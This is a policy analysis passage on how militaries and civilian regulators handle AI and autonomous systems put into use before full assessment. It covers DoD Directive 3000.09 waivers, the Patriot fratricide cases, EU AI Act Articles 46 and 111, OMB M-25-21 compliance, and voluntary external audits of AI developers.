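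The waiver clause does not set an expiry date for waivers, require the senior review to take place later, or require the Deputy Secretary to record what evidence was missing. Civilian agencies, by contrast, have to certify their AI waivers every year.

Another clause partly makes up for this by requiring the senior review for modified versions of a weapon that never passed it, unless they are exempt. A waiver is not an approval, so the first modification should send a waived weapon back to the senior officials, who could review it or grant another waiver. Developers update AI software often, so this could happen within weeks if someone treats a software update as a modification.

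The directive is being revised. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a new review every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, cites the rapid evolution of AI as the reason for the annual reviews. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had also approved rules in this area. A reviewer has to establish which version of the directive applied on the day a weapon was fielded, because a later one may have different exemptions or a different waiver.

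### Software that recommends targets

The directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover a program that analyzes drone video and gives an officer a list of suggested targets but does not fire anything. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

That would close a gap. If an officer has 20 seconds to approve each suggestion and no other source of information, a mistake by the program is likely to become a mistaken strike, and a legal review of the missile would not reveal the problem.

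The two classes of weapon can also be hard to tell apart. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Under the directive, commanders may not use such a weapon outside its approved category, but a reviewer still needs the logs to check whether they complied.

### Cuts to the test office

Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for collecting data after weapons are fielded and decides when a software change calls for further testing.

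On 27 May 2025 Hegseth cut the director's office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within a week. In a Department of Defense memo titled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

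The size of the cut depends on which starting figure is used. Military Times (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff before the cut, 82 of them civilians, while Warren's office, citing congressional auditors, gives 126 authorised civilian posts. The number of weapon programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. On the auditors' figures, there were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut and almost six afterwards.

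GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. But staff told GAO that they were now overseeing more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". For a later reviewer, the lack of documentation matters most, because there is no record of the fault to look up. Troops can sometimes work around a fault, but only if they know about it.

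The reorganisation also interrupted the office's access to the department's raw data from past tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, managed the data, and when its contract stopped, the office's staff lost access for about two months. By 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Warren and her colleagues asked for the reports to be restored.

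Staff were also concerned that the services could use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some operational tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such projects. The others may still have been tested, since the services run their own tests, but nobody independent was routinely checking them.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 under the department's newer name, the Department of War. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate (Department of War, 2026). A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" has authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those that the department, rather than Congress, imposed. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

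Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy. The strategy does not mention it, but on a plain reading the board could waive the directive's testing rules, which the directive's own waiver does not cover. The board could not waive a statute or the law of war. The unclassified text does not require the board to publish its waivers or set an end date for them. Someone reviewing a weapon from 2026 would therefore need to ask for the board's decisions as well as any waiver from the Deputy Secretary.

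Two other parts of the strategy affect the evidence. The department wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. If the models change that often, few will build up a useful service history. The department also plans to base decisions about funding or retiring AI tools mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. Usage is easy to count but is weak evidence of accuracy. Some hospitals, for example, kept Epic's first sepsis model for years despite its poor accuracy. "Mission impact" could be a good measure if it includes harm to the wrong people.

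The department has kept pushing for speed. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to buy counter-drone weapons faster, and a spokesperson for the responsible task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He issued a corrected version in November (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

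Oversight has grown more slowly. By February 2026, the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Congressional auditors say some weapons projects do not closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

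### A friendly aircraft that looked like a missile

The Patriot air-defence system shows how a weapon can harm its own side in a war, and how much investigators can learn afterwards. It used programmed rules rather than machine learning, but it classified targets automatically and gave its crews very little time to dispute the classifications.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and a descending aircraft could meet them. The board thought the criteria should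 have been narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The inquiry also examined factors outside the classification software. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, and the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's identification transponder had answered any signal during the flight. Testing the software alone would not have revealed most of these factors.

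As with antibody tests, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when real targets are rare. If a counter-drone weapon tracks 20 hostile drones and 9,980 harmless objects in a month, and flags 95% of the drones and 0.5% of the harmless objects, it will flag 19 drones and about 50 harmless objects. On a test range with equal numbers of each, over 99% of the same weapon's flags would be correct.

### What combat records can show

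A war produces a lot of data, but much of it is evidence of something slightly different from what a reviewer wants to know.

| Record | What it can establish | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mission logs | Software version, mode, sensor readings, operator's commands | Attacks in which the link failed or the weapon destroyed its own log |
| Strike assessments | Whether the weapon hit something, and often what | Decoys, people inside a building, what a burnt vehicle was before |
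| Operators' reports | Why the crew fired, overrode the system or switched it off | Mistakes nobody noticed, and the experience of crews who died |

The hardest thing to establish is ground truth, meaning what the target really was. A strike assessment may rely on the same kind of image that the software misclassified. If a program mistakes a farm lorry for a rocket launcher, an analyst who sees the burnt-out vehicle may record a successful strike on a launcher. To avoid this, the reviewer needs a source that does not depend on the program's output, such as an intercepted message, an inspection on the ground or a report from local people.

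Missing records add to the uncertainty. Suppose a drone with automatic target recognition makes 200 attacks. Analysts confirm 110 correct targets and 10 wrong ones, and cannot tell what the other 80 were. The error rate is 8% among the known cases but could be anywhere from 5% to 45% across all 200 attacks.

Jamming can cut the video link and also make the drone more likely to pick the wrong target, so the reviewer should not assume that the 80 unknown cases resemble the known ones. It would be better to investigate a random sample of 40 thoroughly. If the drone hit the wrong target in eight of them, the estimated error rate for all 200 attacks would be 13%, with a range of roughly 9% to 19%. That would be enough to show that the drone errs more often than a weapon that hits the wrong target 2% of the time, but not more often than one that does so 10% of the time.

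A military AI system's record goes out of date when the enemy adapts, which rarely happens with a drug. Suppose a drone hit its intended target in 400 of 500 attacks in its first month, but in only 40 of the next 100, after the enemy changed its camouflage and jamming. The overall rate is 73%, which describes neither period. A commander deciding whether to keep using the drone needs the 40% rate, while an investigator looking at a strike in the first month needs the 80% rate. The reviewer should therefore report results by date, place and version, even though this leaves fewer attacks in each group.

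If the service kept the old software and the video, replay can test whether the program identified a vehicle correctly in a given frame. People who have not seen the program's output should label the objects, which also reveals targets that the program missed. Replay is much weaker evidence of how the whole attack would have gone, because the drone's flight path depended partly on what it recognised. A different identification in the third second would have produced different video in the tenth.

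Secrecy limits who can review these systems. A military service has good reason to hide its error rates from an enemy who could exploit them, but this also hides them from outside experts and the families of people killed by mistake. Reviewers with security clearance can see the records, but many of them work for the organisation under review. The June 2026 memorandum reinforces this arrangement. It places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators, according to an article by Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations.

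### Waiting against fielding early

The case for speed is strongest when troops are already under attack and have nothing better. In a speech on the strategy, reported by Air University, Hegseth said that barriers such as test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He has a point, because a regulator who delays a useful defence is also responsible for the risk to troops who go without it, and the resulting deaths seldom appear in test reports. An enemy that changes its methods every few weeks can also make a long test obsolete before it ends.

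However, an untested weapon can kill civilians or troops on its own side, and soldiers who stop trusting it may switch it off when they need it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organisations want lethal autonomous weapons to be regulated internationally or banned. Soldiers gain most from early fielding, but the risk often falls on civilians near the target, who had no part in the decision.

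A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a new defence would save five lives a month, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 100 people. A six-month test that was certain to find the flaw would save an expected 10 lives, but the delay would lead to 30 deaths, so the test would not be worthwhile. Testing for only two weeks would be worthwhile if it found half of such flaws, because it would save an expected five lives and the delay would lead to two or three deaths. If the chance of a flaw were 60%, the full six months would be worthwhile too.

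Nobody knows these numbers when the request arrives. The short test seems worth running in most cases, though people on both sides tend to argue as if the only choices were the full test and none. It should include the conditions most likely to cause a disaster, such as friendly aircraft overhead, civilians near the target or a lost data link. The service can continue the longer tests while troops use the weapon, and it should keep a copy of the software it first sent out.

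If the later results are poor, the service may be able to restrict the weapon instead of withdrawing it, much as regulators cut the passenger C-46's weight limit while they worked out a permanent rule. Commanders could require an operator to select each target, or allow autonomous use only at sea or far from towns. The reviewer should then check how the restriction is enforced, because a limit built into the software is much harder for a tired crew to ignore than an order to leave a switch in one position.

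## European and US rules for AI put into use before assessment

The Pentagon decides for itself when an urgently needed weapon can skip its senior review. Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI begin, civilian bodies there will need an outside authority's permission to use a high-risk system before the usual assessment, although police and disaster services can start using it first and request permission afterwards. US civilian agencies can grant their own exemptions from the federal requirements for high-impact AI, but since April 2026 they have had to stop using any such system that neither meets the requirements nor has an exemption.

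### Who can authorise an unassessed system in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider sells a high-risk system or puts it into service. Article 46 is the exception, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces its text. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, may authorise a specific system for use in its own country. Someone must submit a justified request, and there must be exceptional reasons of one of these kinds:

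- public security;
- the protection of life and health;
- environmental protection;
- the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.

Permission under Article 46 lasts for "a limited period" while the provider completes the conformity assessment "without undue delay". The article sets no maximum in weeks or months.

The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. It can therefore let a provider finish the procedure late, but it cannot relax the requirements. The FDA could authorise a COVID-19 product because it "may be effective", but Article 46 gives a European authority no such option, even in a disaster.

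The authority has to judge whether a system complies before the provider has finished the work needed to show that it does. Article 46 does not specify what evidence is enough, so an authority might refuse almost every request or accept a provider's word.

A system that enters through Article 46 may get more outside scrutiny than one that takes the normal route, because a public authority has to look at it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list whose assessment may involve an outside body.

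The authority must also tell the European Commission and the other member states about each permission. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. If one does, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved, then decides whether the authority must withdraw the permission. A short emergency may be over by then.

Article 46 does not cover AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. A company that wanted hospitals to use a system like CLEWICU in the next pandemic would have to rely on the emergency exceptions in medical device law.

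### Starting first and asking afterwards

In a justified case of urgency, law-enforcement and civil protection authorities may put a high-risk system into service without permission for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety. Environmental damage and threats to infrastructure are not enough by themselves. A disaster agency could use this exception to rescue people from a flooded town, but probably not to protect an empty factory.

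The agency must ask for permission during or after the use, without undue delay. If the authority refuses, the agency must immediately stop using the system and discard all its results and outputs. The authority has no deadline for its decision, so an unassessed system could run for months before a refusal.

According to the recital published by the AI Act Service Desk, these exceptions exist because rapid access to new technology may be crucial for health, safety and the environment. That is a good reason to allow use before assessment, but it does not explain why the law sets no time limit on the decision that follows.

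### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It postponed those duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
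| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 46 | 2 August 2026 | Apparently unchanged |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the exception. That page predates the amendments, but they postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 46 is in Section 5. Article 46 therefore seems to be in force already, as an exception to duties that nobody yet has. A disaster agency that adopts an untested model this winter does not need permission under the Act.

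### Article 111: systems already in use

Many systems adopted before these dates will never need an assessment. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to the operators of an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI apply regardless of a system's age.

The European Union clarified in July that this exemption applies to a system's type and model rather than to each copy. For example, a company that lawfully sells one copy of an applicant-ranking program on 1 December 2027, the day before the duties begin, can keep selling the program for years without further certification, as long as the design stays the same.

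Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. A benefits agency that rushed a high-risk screening model into use in August 2026 would have four years to meet the requirements. A private employer that did the same with a hiring model might never have to meet them.

One argument for exempting older systems is that, without standards or enough assessors, a sudden duty to comply could force organisations to switch off systems that work well. US aviation regulators made a similar concession when they required surplus military aircraft to meet only earlier versions of the civil code, but a private operator's older AI system does not have to meet any version of the Act's high-risk requirements.

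The exemption also discourages companies from redesigning a weak model, because the redesigned model would have to go through the full assessment. Minor updates are harder to classify. For example, retraining a model on new data can change many of its outputs while leaving the rest of the design the same. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as much the same as a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. But a system adopted in an emergency had no first assessment to compare the change with.

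### Orders to correct, withdraw or recall

Market surveillance authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. In EU law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also involves returning or disabling copies that customers already have. This matters for software because, as with the leftover antibody tests, a ban on new sales does not stop people from using what they have already bought.

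The July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office these powers over AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and over systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, by the company that made the model or a related company. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including systems that police forces provide themselves.

Several of the Office's powers would help with an after-the-fact review. It can:

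- enter business premises, copy records and seal them during an inspection;
- order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it;
- order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to judge whether it complied;
- appoint outside experts and auditors;
- fine a company for each day it fails to cooperate, by up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

The order to keep records may be the most useful, because suppliers can delete logs or retire old versions long before a reviewer asks for them. The Office could issue this order in the first week of an emergency and investigate later. It normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a penalty. It must also publish its decisions on non-compliance, with the company's name and the main findings, so other users of the system would learn of them.

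It must first send the company its preliminary findings, and it must tell the national authorities concerned before a withdrawal or recall. It can also accept binding promises from the company instead of finding a breach, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks those promises or gave false information.

At least on a plain reading, none of these powers seems to apply to an older system that Article 111 exempts. If the Act does not apply to the system's operators, they have no duties under it to breach. To act against them, a regulator would need to show that the design had changed significantly or that the system fell under one of the bans, or else use other law, such as data protection law.

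### A flood model refused after three weeks

Suppose a river floods a European city on 3 March 2028, after the Annex III duties have begun. The civil protection agency starts using a model that ranks 4,000 addresses by how urgently the people there need rescue. The Act lists systems that set priorities for emergency services as high-risk. The agency requests permission on 6 March, and the market surveillance authority refuses on 24 March because the developer cannot document the model's training data.

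The agency acted lawfully up to that point because people's lives were in immediate danger and it asked for permission within three days. A private water company could not lawfully have started the same model without getting permission first.

The authority may give permission only if the system meets the requirements, so it would be correct to refuse a model with missing documents even if that model had saved lives. This strictness makes it harder for an agency to use an emergency as an excuse for poor preparation, but it also means that a refusal does not show the model was dangerous.

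On 24 March the agency has to switch the model off at once. If crews are still working through its list, dispatchers must go back to ranking emergency calls by hand. Article 46 has no exception like the one that let hydroxychloroquine patients finish their course. An agency that starts using a model without permission therefore needs enough staff to return to ranking calls by hand the same day.

The duty to discard outputs is harder to apply. The agency can delete its ranked list, but crews have already acted on it. Article 46 does not specify what happens to an evacuation order based on the model's forecast, or to dispatch records that repeat its rankings.

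Deleting the list would also destroy evidence. Suppose crews visited the 1,500 highest-ranked addresses, which included 50 of the 500 homes (10%) in a district with few water sensors and 1,450 of the 3,500 homes (41%) elsewhere. A reviewer could compare the rankings with the watermarks on the walls to find out whether the district was safer or the model had failed to detect the water. Without the list, neither the reviewer nor the family of someone who drowned there could check.

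The rule makes more sense for the police. If a face-recognition system used without authorisation has named a suspect, officers should not keep using the match once authorisation is refused. Banning further use of the output and keeping a sealed copy for investigators would be enough to prevent this. It is unclear whether a sealed copy would count as "discarded", so the agency should ask the authority before deleting anything. The Act also requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which suggests that lawmakers did not want every trace to disappear. The agency could also keep the model and its inputs, which are not outputs, so that a reviewer could rerun the model on them.

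If the flood had come in March 2027, the agency would not have needed permission, and the missing documents would have had no consequence under Article 46. It could have kept using the same model without complying until August 2030, unless it significantly changed the design after December 2027.

### How the US memorandum would treat the same model

If a US federal agency used the flood model, the OMB memorandum, known as M-25-21, would apply. It has seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Apart from testing before deployment and an impact assessment, the agency must:

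- monitor the system for harm and for changes in how staff use it;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model still has to test it. OMB suggests sending queries and studying the answers, or giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. Both methods also work on a system already in use, provided the supplier still runs the same version.

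The agency's chief AI officer can let it use the model before it completes this work, either by waiving one or more of the practices or by certifying the model as a pilot. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and people must be able to opt out where possible, though someone waiting on a roof for rescue could hardly make an informed choice about opting out. The memorandum does not set a maximum scale or duration, so a pilot could grow into normal use without a clear point at which the exemption ends.

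| | EU, Article 46 | US, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A market surveillance authority | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| What the exception removes | The need to finish the assessment first | One or more of the practices themselves |
| How long it lasts | A limited period, while the assessment continues | No end date, but the officer certifies it every year |
| Who learns of it | The Commission and other member states | OMB within 30 days, and the public through a summary |
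| If the system has no permission or waiver and does not comply | Stop at once and discard the outputs | "Safely discontinue" it, with no rule on outputs |

The American rule would be better for the flood victims, since a safe shutdown could leave time to finish the rescue list. The European rule makes the decision more independent, because the agency that wants to use the model does not decide whether to allow it.

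### What US agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the best public account of what agencies had done by the 3 April 2026 deadline. It draws on the agencies' published inventories and their replies to FedScoop's questions.

| Agency | What happened |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four or moved them back to pre-deployment |
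| Labor | Reported that it had paused or ended any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
| State | Retired one pilot; two other uses had no information about appeals |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; kept its one high-impact use, though independent review and monitoring plans were unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
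| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact; waived independent review for another tool |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory and did not reply |

FedScoop describes only one waiver, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy had not classified the tool as high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver. No agency seems to have used a waiver as OMB intended, for a critical system that could not wait for the full checks.

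Agencies may have avoided waivers because other options involved less work. An agency that decides a use is not high-impact must publish a summary, but unlike with a waiver, it sends its reasons to OMB only on request and does not have to renew the decision. An agency can also move a system back to "pre-deployment", where the requirements do not apply.

Some of the reclassifications look reasonable. An office assistant that drafts emails is not normally the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the inventories do not give outsiders enough information to tell whether a label was changed because it was wrong or because the new one was convenient.

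The memorandum's risk rules contain no procedure for extending the deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency and NASA gave themselves extra time by continuing AI uses that had not yet met all the requirements. OMB had instructed agencies to discontinue such uses, but FedScoop reports no penalty for either agency.

The missing inventories matter more because of systems like Mobile Fortify, an app that Homeland Security officers use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, did not accept that as an excuse, because the department had known the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since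 March 2024.

The deadline led agencies to end or pause some uses, which few of the other rules for existing systems have done. The inventories show which practices an agency reported completing but not how accurate a system was, so a reader cannot tell whether the agencies shut down their worst systems or just those with the least paperwork.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The memorandum covers federal agencies' use of AI, not the companies that make it. The White House has relied on promises from the largest developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory framework.

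The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

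The December deadline applies only to hiring an auditor. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Little is known about what the auditors will examine. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes their job as "to monitor model safety". It also describes internal controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. "Monitor" suggests continuing work, which could include models already in use, but the published commitments do not mention released models. They also do not give the auditors power to order a correction or withdrawal, or require them to publish their findings. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to examine only its next model.

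Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be paid to assess them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is easy to confirm by reading the commitments. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties and state what they left out, so that customers don't mistake a narrow check for approval of the whole system.

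She also describes a new service from two American organisations that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents. Repeat testing suits products that change often, but quarterly tests may be too infrequent. If a company updates its model every month, two of every three versions would never be tested.

### Should the main check come before release or afterwards?

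The EU has chosen in principle to check high-risk AI before release. The US government relies more on companies' own controls and on intervening when something goes wrong, although it has started to look at some models early. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of a June presidential order, advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access before release.

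Supporters of checks before release can argue that a company will pay to collect evidence if it cannot sell its product without it, but has less reason to look for problems once it is selling. The FDA learned this with antibody tests and concluded that it should have required authorisation first. The federal deadline supports the same argument. Agencies had a year to document systems they were already using, and several had not finished or published anything when it ended.

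The best evidence for the opposing view is that EU lawmakers postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months because the standards and many of the authorities were not ready. A rule that requires an assessment nobody can yet carry out must either be postponed or block good systems along with bad ones. During the postponement, new systems can enter service without any assessment under the Act, and Article 111 may then exempt them indefinitely. If the EU had put more effort into examining systems already in use, it might now know more about which ones cause harm.

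Checks before release also miss faults that depend on local conditions. Hospitals got very different results from the same sepsis model, and no test at the developer's office would have shown how each hospital's staff responded to its alerts. Frequent updates make the problem worse. If a company released a new model every 30 days and gave the government the full 30 days to review each one, it would always have a model under review.

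In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls. According to Fortune (2026), it then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before making them available again. This shows that a government can remove a major AI product after release and let it return once the company has made changes. But the government used a law written to control exports, and a check before release might have found the weakness without interrupting anyone's work.

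The government has not published the framework it uses to review new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. His criticism applies whether the review comes before or after release. If the criteria are secret, a hospital or agency already using a model cannot tell whether the government has examined the risks that matter to it.

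The two positions are closer than they sound on real emergencies, since hardly anyone thinks a disaster agency should wait months for a full assessment while people are in danger. The disagreement is over what should happen if the later review is never done. Under Article 46 the permission is temporary, so an agency that never completes the assessment should eventually have to stop using the system. Under Article 111 a private operator can keep using its system by default. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop, but each agency decides whether it has complied.
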